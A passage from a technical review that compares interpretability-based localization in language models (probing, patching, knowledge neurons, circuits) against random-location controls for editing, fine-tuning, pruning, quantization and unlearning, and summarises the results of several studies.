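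The edits were also less local than they seem. Wang and Veitch restricted b, but not a, to the chosen heads, so the strength a·o depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information about truthfulness from a probed head in the same layer. They mention that the strength could have been constant, and repeating the experiment that way would be a useful check.

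Another limit is that the heads were chosen by probing, and patching might have identified heads more likely to be the right location. Better evidence from patching would raise the odds, before any edit, that the location is right, but it would not change how often edits succeed at random heads. That success rate limits how much evidence a successful edit provides.

There is also evidence that the choice of heads can matter even with training. In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained a fixed vector for each of about 3% of the model's heads. Their own way of choosing heads was to train a scaling factor for every head and keep the heads with the largest factors. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions on which the model preferred the truthful answer.

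| Model | No training | Random heads | Probed heads | LoFiT heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

The probed heads beat the random ones by 10.5 points in Llama 2 7B, but only by about 2 in the other models. Training random heads gave between 61% and 91% of the improvement from training the LoFiT heads. Yin and colleagues also tried heads chosen for a different task. These lowered the TruthfulQA score by as much as 10 points, and in Llama 2 13B they could do worse than random heads. On a task about family relationships, random heads did about as well as the chosen ones.

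So random heads do not always work as well as chosen ones. The two studies may differ because Yin and colleagues used fixed vectors, which could not draw on other heads in the layer, and because they used multiple-choice scores, where Wang and Veitch also saw some advantage for probed heads. Either way, a large improvement at the chosen heads would have been weak evidence that the location was right without the comparison to random heads.

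### The dispute over knowledge neurons

A similar argument has run for years over individual neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few MLP neurons express each fact in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They scored each neuron by raising its activation w from 0 to its normal value and adding up the effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

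score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selected the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of a fact, about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen for high activation. Doubling the selected neurons' activations raised the probability by 31%.

The first result is less impressive than it seems because Dai and colleagues confirmed the neurons with nearly the same measurement they had used to select them. The integral they used for selection equals P(w) − P(0), the probability lost when a neuron alone is set to zero. They also adjusted a threshold until an average of two to five neurons remained, so the small number partly reflects their method. Their better evidence is that the neurons were more active on new web texts that mentioned both the subject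 and the answer (0.485 on average) than on texts that mentioned only the subject (0.019).

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They looked for neurons that make BERT choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. They found one neuron for singular and another for plural, about as localized as the neurons for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which often but not always precedes plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together more than a rule of grammar.

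These shifts in probability rarely changed BERT's choice. Across four sets of sentences, suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues conclude that the rest of the model still determines the final choice.

They also criticised ROME. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as Canada's capital, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

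The grammar result shows that finding a few influential neurons and changing the output through them is not enough to establish that they hold a *fact*. The neurons identified as holding facts may still be the right ones, since a model could have neurons for both facts and grammar. The failure of the capital edit to work in reverse is weaker evidence, because models often learn a fact in only one direction in ordinary training too.

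Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether localization methods find the same neurons for different wordings of a fact. They measured what share of the neurons found for any wording also appeared for at least one other. In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts fell below their threshold for consistency by all three methods. Even the facts above the threshold averaged only 0.16 to 0.19 on this measure. They also scored how well the effect of erasing the neurons for one wording carried over to other wordings, which was 0.04 for inconsistent facts and 0.30 for consistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

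Chen and colleagues propose that the neurons are tied to particular phrasings of a question, and that attention selects which ones to use. This fits their results better than the idea that each fact has a fixed set of neurons. If they are right, an edit tested on a single prompt may confirm only where the model handles that prompt.

### Controls for confirming a location

A convincing confirmation needs a comparison with many random locations of the same size, preferably from the same layers. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) show that a single random comparison can be badly misleading. In a model that answers questions about images, they steered sets of 100 attention heads towards the part of the image with the right answer or towards a wrong one. The difference this made to the right answer's probability ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 across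 random sets from the same layers. None of the 12 sets chosen by established methods was significantly better than its random controls.

Kadir and Sonntag got a clearer result when they stopped the heads from attending to the image. For two of the 12 sets, this lowered the right answer's probability by about 12 percentage points, a drop 17 to 19 standard deviations larger than the average for 250 random sets. To claim that the model relies on a location, researchers need this kind of test rather than steering.

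Researchers should choose a location using one set of data and test it on another, and the test should include an unrelated task. Huang (2026) did both in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, choosing the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most harmed a copying task. On new examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, and none of 1,000 random sets from the same layers reached that figure. But when Huang compared the heads' effects on copying and arithmetic, they were not reliably more specific to copying than random heads were (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat). The heads clearly matter for copying but may also matter for many other tasks.

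The code can also change a different part of the model from the one intended, so this is worth checking. Huang found an existing program that was supposed to remove one attention head but acted after the layer had mixed all the heads together. Its scores barely correlated with the correct ones (0.057), and the two sets of scores shared none of their top five heads.

Every location being compared should get an equally good edit, with the same objective, data and amount of tuning. If only the favoured location gets a well-tuned edit, a better result there may come from the tuning. The settings can still differ between locations. Wang and Veitch used a learning rate 20 times higher for single heads than for all the heads together, because edits to fewer heads benefited from a higher rate.

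Finally, an intervention should work better at sites with higher location scores. Testing this requires comparing many sites or many facts, not just observing a single success. Causal tracing failed this test when Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for sign errors in mathematics, where localization was strong in every model but steering success ranged from 4% to 93%.

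Researchers should decide what result would count as success before they run the test. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) set two conditions in advance: the effect had to be at least two standard deviations and at least twice that of matched random components. When a model explained its own decisions, the top 24 components had 2.42 times the effect of random ones, above the required ratio of two, but the result did not pass the full check on separate examples.

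## Fine-tuning and compressing the located parts

Researchers also use patching scores to decide which parts of a model to train and which to remove. If a few components produce a behaviour, training only those might improve it with less compute and less damage to the rest of the model. Parts with low scores might be safe to delete. To find out whether the scores help with either task, a researcher has to train or delete randomly chosen parts as well and compare the results.

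### Why full fine-tuning is not a sufficient comparison

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "(True AND True) OR False". Training all the weights gave an accuracy of 69.3%. Training only the 20% that scored highest on a fast approximation to patching gave 87.5%, and training a random 20% gave 88.3%, so the improvement over full training is not evidence that the scores located the right weights.

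Training the located weights differs from full fine-tuning in two ways, because it trains fewer weights and it trains particular ones. A random set of the same size separates the two effects:

located − full = (random − full) + (located − random)

18.2 = 19.0 + (−0.8)

All of the improvement therefore came from training fewer weights, which can help because it limits how much the model changes. Full fine-tuning can also be a weak baseline if its settings are poor, and in the same study it reached only 15.7% on arithmetic.

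For a fair comparison, the random set should have the same number of weights and the same mix of attention and MLP parts as the located parts. As with edits, every option should get the same data and amount of tuning, and the comparison should include more than one random set.

### Fine-tuning 30% of the weights

Seth and colleagues made this comparison with CircuitKIT, the library they had used to compare methods for finding circuits. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 examples from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and tested it on another 300. They trained either the top 30% of components under one of four rankings, a random 30%, or the whole model. Three of the rankings came from circuit methods. The fourth, Taylor, uses gradients to estimate how much the model's loss would change without each component. The table gives the accuracies.

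| Ranking | Top 30% | Random 30% | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 0.697 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| EAP-IG | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| EAP | 0.653 | 0.657 | 0.683 |
| Taylor | 0.690 | 0.663 | 0.663 |

The largest gain over random parts was 3.0 percentage points, or nine of the 300 questions. Accuracy under full training, which involves no choice of parts, varied by 2.0 points between runs with the same data and settings, so a gain of 3.0 points could easily be noise. Across 16 combinations of ranking method and model, the average difference between the chosen parts and random ones was −0.001.

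The choice of parts also made little difference to general language ability, which Seth and colleagues measured by perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better). The original model's perplexity was 11.05. It rose to between 11.6 and 14.1 after training the chosen parts, and to between 11.7 and 13.9 after training random ones. Full training raised it to between 14.2 and 22.0. Freezing 70% of the weights therefore limited the loss of general ability, whether the parts left trainable were chosen or random.

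In this experiment, training the located parts was unlikely to do much better than training random parts, since even training the whole model hardly did. The task may also have been too easy to learn. Accuracy before training was 0.413, which is worse than guessing, but the same model scored 0.755 on BoolQ under the evaluation procedure that Seth and colleagues used for pruning. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to answer in the expected format, which a model could probably learn through training on many different parts.

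### Pruning 30% of the model

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing some of its parts. Seth and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 30% of the attention and MLP parts of the same model, without further training, and measured how much of its original BoolQ accuracy of 0.755 remained. Two of the rankings in the table come from standard pruning methods that don't use circuits or gradients. Magnitude ranks parts by the size of their weights, and Wanda also considers the size of their inputs.

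| Ranking | Accuracy retained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 102.7% | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156.2 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 56.0 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.9% | about 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2% | 1,406.6 |
| Magnitude | 50.1% | 3,335.1 |
| Wanda | 50.1% | about 13,000 |

The choice of parts matters a great deal here. The gap is larger than it looks from the percentages, because guessing would get half of the questions right, which is 66% of the original accuracy. The five lowest-ranked methods in the table fall below that level, so the resulting models could no longer do the task.

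Seth and colleagues scored ten ranking methods on patching faithfulness, the measure they also used to compare circuits on the John and Mary task. Methods with higher scores tended to retain less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78, p = 0.010). EAP-IG, for example, had strong patching faithfulness but retained only 57.1% of the accuracy.

Patching faithfulness doesn't seem to predict how well a ranking will work for pruning. The results don't establish that more faithful circuits are generally worse for pruning, because several of the ten methods left models that did worse than guessing, so the order among those methods means little. The correlation also changed sign on other tasks in the wider set of experiments.

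Patching gives a low score to a part that does the same work on both prompts, even if the model needs that work. A ranking based on patching could therefore mark the part for deletion.

Retained accuracy also doesn't show whether the rest of the model still works. Pruning with IBCircuit kept nearly all of the BoolQ accuracy but raised perplexity to 14 times that of the original model. The model pruned with EAP-IG had the lowest perplexity of any pruned model in the table, but it failed at BoolQ.

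### Quantization

Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Seth and colleagues tested nine methods of ranking a model's parts on two models. They stored most weights in 3 bits and used each ranking to choose which parts to keep at higher precision.

Patching faithfulness had a rank correlation of +0.23 with retained accuracy (p = 0.55). Ablation faithfulness, the version of the score that sets parts to zero, had a correlation of +0.73 (p = 0.031). Seth and colleagues suggest that setting parts to zero is more like the damage from quantization. This is plausible, but nine methods are too few to establish that one score predicts retained accuracy better than the other. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the patching correlation runs from −0.5 to 0.8, which includes +0.73.

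### Why the results differ between uses

Seth and colleagues attribute the results to what each method does to the low-ranked parts. Pruning deletes them, so a mistake in the ranking can remove something essential. Quantization keeps a less precise version of every part, so a mistake does less damage. Fine-tuning leaves the frozen parts working as before, and the parts that change may be able to learn the task wherever they are in the model.

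This explains why pruning is so sensitive to the ranking. The explanation is less convincing as a general claim about fine-tuning, because 30% is a large share of a model. A random 30% will on average contain 30% of any important set of parts, which may be enough to learn an easy task. Choosing the parts well could matter more when fine-tuning fewer of them or learning a harder task.

The evidence is also narrow. Seth and colleagues ran each of these experiments with one random seed, and the pruning and fine-tuning tables cover one model and one dataset. They report broadly similar results for Gemma-3-4B-IT and for a second task. But full training on 500 examples was unstable in Gemma, so the comparison with full training is less informative for that model.

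### Two methods that beat random choices

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, report clear gains from a method they call CircuitLoRA. Ordinary LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of the addition determines how many new parameters it has. CircuitLoRA gives a higher rank to selected layers:

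1. Fine-tune the model, and use EAP-IG to find the circuit for the task before and after training.
2. Add up the changes in the scores of the circuit's connections for each layer, and select the five layers with the largest totals.
3. Return to the original model and fine-tune it again, with rank 32 in those five layers and rank 8 in the others.

The main control, RandomLoRA, uses the same ranks but selects the five layers at random. The table gives accuracies for Pythia-1.4B, averaged over five runs. Ordinary LoRA has slightly more trainable parameters than the other two.

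| Task | LoRA, rank 16 | RandomLoRA | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Number sequences | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiples | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

There is still a gain over the random baseline, averaging 4.0 points. When Wang, Hu and colleagues raised the ranks to 64 and 32, the average advantage fell to about 2 points.

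Some of the gain may come from the learning rate, however. For number sequences, which show the largest advantage, CircuitLoRA trained the selected layers at twice the learning rate of the others. On the other tasks, the selected layers also had their own rates, which were usually higher. The paper gives no separate rates for the random layers in RandomLoRA. If those layers were trained at the ordinary rate, the two methods differ in learning-rate tuning as well as in the choice of layers.

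CircuitLoRA also has to fine-tune the model once before it can choose the layers, because its choice depends on how training changes the circuit. Its success therefore doesn't show that patching the original model would have found the right layers. A useful extra control would be to select the layers whose weights changed most in that first round, which doesn't require finding a circuit.

On two-step calculations such as (61 − 45) × 45, Wang, Hu and colleagues partly avoided the extra round of training by combining the circuits for the separate operations. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 62.3% with randomly chosen layers and 67.2% with layers chosen using the task's own circuit.

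LoFiT, the earlier method that trains vectors at selected attention heads, also worked better overall with its selected heads than with random ones. Yin and colleagues report an average accuracy of 73.4% with the selected heads and 69.4% with random ones, across TruthfulQA and two other tasks in three models. Accuracy without training was about 38%, so training vectors at random heads gave nearly nine-tenths of the improvement.

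The advantage averaged 6.4 points on TruthfulQA and 4.9 on questions that require reasoning from an edited fact, but was close to zero on the task about family relationships.

LoFiT also chooses its heads without patching. It selects them using scaling factors learned by training on the target task, so, like CircuitLoRA, it uses information about what training changes.

Yin and colleagues also found that LoFiT preserved other abilities. After LoFiT training on TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 60.5% on three other benchmarks, compared with 60.0% before training and 58.8% after LoRA. They didn't run this test with random heads. Given CircuitKIT's results, the benefit may come from training very few parameters.

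### Circuits can move during training

Patching the original model shows which parts matter before fine-tuning, but the model may come to rely on others as it is trained. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this in Mistral-7B. They trained it to perform a target task while keeping its performance on elementary science questions. For each task they found a circuit of 800 weight matrices, then compared training only the circuit, training 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP parts, and training everything.

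On arithmetic, training only the circuit worked much better than training the whole model, but not substantially better than training randomly chosen matrices. Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute this to changes in the circuit. They tracked how strongly each connection affected the output and found that these effects shifted considerably during full fine-tuning, even on tasks the model could already do. Training only the original circuit freezes some of the parts that the model would otherwise have started to use.

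To test this explanation, the researchers took the circuit from a fully fine-tuned model, then trained only those parts in the original model. On arithmetic, this worked much better than training the original model's own circuit. Training a larger circuit from the original model also worked better than training random parts, perhaps because it included more of the parts that would become important. Attention parts shifted more than MLP parts, so patching the original model may be a better guide for tasks that depend mainly on MLP layers.

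Finding the later circuit by training the whole model first defeats much of the purpose. *Beyond Static Interpretability* proposes a way to predict it. The method trains the model very briefly, on 1% of the data and at 1% of the usual learning rate, to find the direction in which the weights start to move. It then estimates each part's effect further along that direction:

predicted effect = current effect + ½ (S₀ + S_K) · KΔθ

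Here Δθ is the change in the weights during the brief training, and K is how many times further to extend it. S₀ and S_K measure, at the start and end of the extended change, how sensitive the part's effect is to the weights. The method averages the predictions for ten values of K.

The table shows the accuracy from training 20% of Mistral-7B's weights, chosen in four ways.

| Choice of weights | Boolean expressions | Arithmetic |
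|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 |
| Scores in the original model | 87.5 | 55.8 |
| Scores after the brief training | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| Predicted scores | 98.5 | 98.8 |

Scores in the original model gave a 12-point advantage on arithmetic but were no better than chance for Boolean expressions. The brief training alone, without the prediction formula, produced most of the advantage on arithmetic. The formula mattered more as the calculations became longer and harder. These tasks all have very short answers, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning usually involves much longer ones.

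These studies suggest that a ranking is more likely to help fine-tuning if it uses some information about how training will change the model. This would explain why CircuitLoRA and LoFiT beat random choices and the circuits in CircuitKIT did not, although the studies also differed in their tasks, models and the number of parts they trained.

### Checking a ranking before using it

The ranking matters enough in pruning that the only safe check is to prune the model and test it. The test should cover both the target task and ordinary text, since a model can keep one ability and lose the other. It should also include a Taylor ranking, which doesn't require finding a circuit. In CircuitKIT's test, pruning with a Taylor ranking retained more accuracy than pruning with any of the circuit methods.

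It makes sense to fine-tune randomly chosen parts first. If they do as well as the best full training run, choosing the parts more carefully can add little. If they fall well short, a pilot study can compare the located parts with several random sets, using the number of parts planned for the final run. Any special learning rates should apply to the random sets too.

The number of parts selected can change the result. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) compared circuits for programming-language syntax with 30 random sets of the same size, measuring the effect of patching rather than training. The circuit beat the random sets in only one combination of model and programming language when the search kept the top 12 components, but in six when it kept 40. A pilot at one size is therefore weak evidence about results at another.

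The pilot also needs enough test questions. With 300 questions and accuracies near 0.67, the standard error of the difference between two independent results is about 3.8 points, so a 3-point gain would be hard to distinguish from chance. About 2,000 questions would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points. Testing both models on the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, but results would still vary between training runs, so the pilot should repeat the training with several random seeds.

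## Unlearning at the located parameters

Unlearning means changing a model's weights so that it no longer stores or outputs specific knowledge, such as a person's phone number or hazardous technical information. Retraining the model without the relevant text would do this, but is too expensive for a large model. Researchers instead train the finished model further, using a forget set of questions it should stop answering and a retain set it should still answer. Localization seems useful because training only the parameters that store the knowledge might remove it with little damage to anything else.

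Unlearning is a harder test of a location than editing. An edit succeeds when the model gives the new answer, even if the old fact is still somewhere in the weights, but after unlearning, nobody should be able to recover the old fact. In the three-part chain that placed the Space Needle in Seattle, disabling the copier, which only moves the answer, stops the model from answering "Seattle" but leaves the fact in the lookup. Training the model on a few other landmarks may then repair the copier and bring back the answer, even though the new training data never mentioned the Space Needle.

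Researchers therefore need to test unlearning with more than the original question. They can reword it or ask it in another form, such as multiple choice, which may retrieve the fact through a different computation in the model. They can also test relearning by training the model on half of the forgotten facts and asking about the other half. If the facts are independent, any that the model recovers from the second half must have remained in its weights.

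There is evidence that knowledge often survives unlearning. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts and checked what unlearning did to them. Existing methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use when the model ran. Removing the vectors themselves removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

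### The lookup or the route to the answer

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of choosing which parts of a model to train. One used causal tracing or attribution patching, which rank components by their effect on the output. The other was to work out which MLP layers look up the fact to be unlearned.

They expected the first approach to pick the wrong parts. The components that extract an answer and deliver it to the output serve many facts and affect the output directly, so they should score highly. The lookup is spread over several layers and acts through those components, so it should score lower. Training the high-scoring components would block the usual route to the answer but leave the fact in the model.

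They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and two sets of facts: the sports of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football, and statements from CounterFact. For the athletes, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations. They treated the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly, roughly layers 2 to 8, as the place where the model looks up the sport. CounterFact answers don't fall into a few categories, so they used path patching instead. They first found the components with a direct effect on the answer's score, then the MLP layers with the largest effect through those components.

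They fine-tuned only the chosen parts, and included facts the model was meant to keep and ordinary text in the training to limit the damage. For comparison, they trained random components, random MLP layers, all the MLP layers and the whole model. The sets chosen by tracing, by the lookup analysis and at random each had the same number of parameters.

In one task, the models had to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives accuracy on the original prompt, on multiple-choice questions about the same athletes, and on the athletes whose sports the models were supposed to retain.

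| Parts trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Retained athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |

After unlearning was applied to the parts chosen by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport on the original prompt. It still chose the right sport on three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions, so it had not lost the knowledge. Unlearning applied to the lookup layers worked on both the original prompt and the multiple-choice questions.

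The advantage over training the whole model is less convincing. With four options, a model that knew nothing and guessed evenly would score 25%. Every forgotten athlete also played basketball, so a model could score below that just by avoiding the word "basketball".

Another task avoids this problem because the athletes to forget came from all three sports. The researchers trained the model to give a wrong sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models trained at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models trained at other parts. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half of these athletes. Models edited at the traced parts recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information about the other half, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers.

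However, training random components, random MLP layers, all the MLP layers or the whole model gave results competitive with training the lookup layers on this relearning test. The test is therefore good evidence against training the parts that tracing selects, but only weak evidence for choosing the lookup layers over a random selection. The multiple-choice results are better evidence for the lookup layers, because training them beat every alternative on that measure.

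Relearning was uninformative on the other tasks. When the models had to forget all the basketball players, every version recovered completely, but that could have been because a model can learn from half of the players that the rest play basketball too. On CounterFact, no version regained more than 7%.

Causal tracing also selected the extraction parts less consistently than Guo and colleagues expected. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLP layers and 9% of those in the lookup layers, which fits their account. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction parameters and 36% of the lookup parameters. In the original causal tracing study, Meng and colleagues interpreted the layers with the largest effects as the lookup, so the results of tracing may vary with the model and the set-up.

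On CounterFact, the researchers found the lookup layers by patching, but they measured the effect on the components that extract the answer instead of the total effect on the output. The result therefore also doesn't count against patching in general.

### Unlearning where the location is known

Researchers can misidentify where a model looks up a fact, so localized unlearning might fail only because they chose the wrong parameters. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by putting the knowledge in a known place.

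They first tested three existing methods of choosing parameters on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The model had to forget 10% of the set. The methods chose among value vectors. Each MLP neuron has one, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. They trained either the 10% of these vectors that a method ranked highest or a random 10%, to make the answers the model had to forget less likely.

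More thorough unlearning usually does more damage, so comparing methods at an arbitrary stopping point can be misleading. Lee and colleagues mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions and measured forgetting and retention for each mixture. The trade-off score is the area under the resulting curve. Their second measure is TOFU's forget quality at the point where the model keeps 95% of its general performance. Higher values are better on both measures.

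| Vectors trained | Llama 3.1 8B: trade-off | Llama 3.1 8B: forget quality | OLMo 2 7B: trade-off | OLMo 2 7B: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random choice came first in all four columns, although its lead over WAGLE on Llama's trade-off score is within the variation between runs. WAGLE was designed to choose individual weights rather than whole vectors, so the researchers repeated the test with individual weights. Randomly chosen weights still did slightly better on both measures.

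The main experiment removed any doubt about the location:

1. They trained a model on the retain set only, using all its weights. This is what a perfectly unlearned model should look like.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors. Everything it learned from the forget set was therefore due to changes in them.
3. They unlearned the forget set in two ways, once by changing only the planted vectors and once by changing only a different random 10%.

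The experiment compared the true location with the wrong one for four unlearning methods in two models on both measures, which gives 16 comparisons, each with five random seeds. On average, the true location did better in nine of them and the wrong location in seven. The smallest p-value was 0.31. Five runs could miss a small advantage, but there is no sign of a large one.

This may be because these methods train only the final output, which many different weight changes can produce. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each MLP layer's output to match the same layer's output in the model from step 1. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

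These results show how easily other weights can compensate for planted ones, but the study's main tests didn't include relearning. Suppose the planted vectors add 3 to the score of an author's birthplace. Training other vectors to add −3 would hide the answer without changing the planted vectors. Further training that disturbed those other vectors could bring the answer back. Every measure Lee and colleagues used, including the outputs of the MLP layers, would give the same result for this model as for one that had lost the knowledge.

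Some researchers do report that localization helps. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning only the parameters chosen by its method, DEL, balanced unlearning and accuracy better than earlier approaches did. But beating earlier ways of choosing parameters is not enough to show that location matters. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, WAGLE beat MemFlex in three of the four columns and still lost to a random choice of parameters.

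### Planting personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted knowledge in known weights but added a relearning test. They continued pretraining two OLMo models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters) on ordinary text mixed with data about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers.

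They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers. The groups' sets of weights did not overlap. When a training example concerned someone in group g, the update to weight i was:

update to weight i = mask of group g at i × ordinary update

The mask was 1 for the group's own weights and 0 for all others, so a person's data could change only the 5% of eligible weights assigned to their group. Ordinary text changed all the weights, which helped preserve general ability. With 1% or 2% per group, the models did not memorise enough of the data. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so the data to forget was confined to a known 15% of the eligible weights, which the retain set's data could not change.

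To measure whether an unlearning method found the right weights, they gave each weight a score, such as the size of its change during unlearning. The method's precision is then:

precision = P(a planted weight scores higher than another weight) + ½ P(the two tie)

"Planted" means belonging to the forget groups. A method that changes weights regardless of location gets 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one gets 1. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the best result for each method.

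They tested three ordinary methods. AlphaEdit is a relative of ROME that edits MLP layers 4 to 8, which were chosen based on earlier causal tracing. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. SimNPO trains the whole model to make the answers to be forgotten less likely. For comparison, OracleGrad used simple training on both the forget and retain sets, but was given the true location and could change only the planted weights. The table gives the results for email addresses in the 1B model. The middle columns show the share of answer tokens the model still predicted correctly.

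| Method | Precision | Forget set | Retain set | Change on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 |

OracleGrad could change only the planted weights, so its high precision is not a finding in itself. We would expect a precision below 1 if some of those weights stayed the same. If 17% of them did, and each weight were scored by the size of its change, the precision would be 0.83 + ½ × 0.17, or 0.915.

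Although its precision was close to chance, SimNPO made the model forget most of the email addresses. OracleGrad made it forget more of them with slightly less damage. The difference in damage was much larger in the 7B model, where SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 28.8 points and OracleGrad lowered it by 1.5.

The researchers then fine-tuned each unlearned model on personal data that was in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They asked for the forgotten data up to 200 times per person and counted how many of the 100 people had their details revealed at least once. In the email test, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked the least.

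For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad. MemFlex, with a precision of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. Robustness in these cases therefore did not require changing the right weights, at least against this attack. Boglioni and colleagues describe the attack as straightforward and say it may be too weak at the 7B scale.

### What caused the difference?

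Boglioni and colleagues compared OracleGrad only with methods that differ from it in training objective and in how many weights they could change, as well as in which ones. Isolating the effect of location would require running the same objective on a random 15% of the weights outside the planted ones. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of control and found no advantage for the true location, but they did not test relearning.

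Some of OracleGrad's advantage on email addresses in the relearning test may come from its lower starting accuracy. In the 1B model, accuracy on email tokens was 17.7% with SimNPO and 1.6% with OracleGrad before the extra training. The two methods were equally robust for phone and licence numbers, where SimNPO's starting accuracy was only 1.7% and 0.9%, respectively.

Results for MemFlex suggest that thorough forgetting is not enough to make unlearning robust to relearning either. In the 1B model, MemFlex reduced recall of the licence numbers to 0.0% of tokens, yet the researchers found it unusually robust in only one case, the phone numbers in the 7B model. A model can score low before relearning and still recover the knowledge easily.

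Some data may also be hard to remove by any method. Models unlearned with SimNPO and with OracleGrad tended to leak the same people's details, although this comparison is based on few leaks. Cheng, Chen and colleagues argue in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* that difficulty depends partly on the circuits the model uses to produce each answer, and they propose a score that estimates it before unlearning begins.

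Lee and colleagues show that changing the wrong weights can stop a model from giving planted answers just as well as changing the right ones. Guo and colleagues show that changing the parts with the largest effect on the output can leave knowledge in the model that other questions and further training recover. LACUNA suggests that changing the right weights makes recovery harder, but the methods it compares also differ in other ways that could explain the result. The choice of weights may therefore matter less for stopping the model from giving an answer than for preventing the answer from coming back.

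That last claim still needs a direct test, which would combine Lee and colleagues' random control with LACUNA's relearning test and stop each method at the same level of forgetting. Anyone who wants to unlearn at a site found by patching can similarly compare that site with random sets and the whole model, without knowing the true location. There is little reason to prefer the located site until it does better than both on multiple-choice questions and relearning.

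### Text that models memorise on their own

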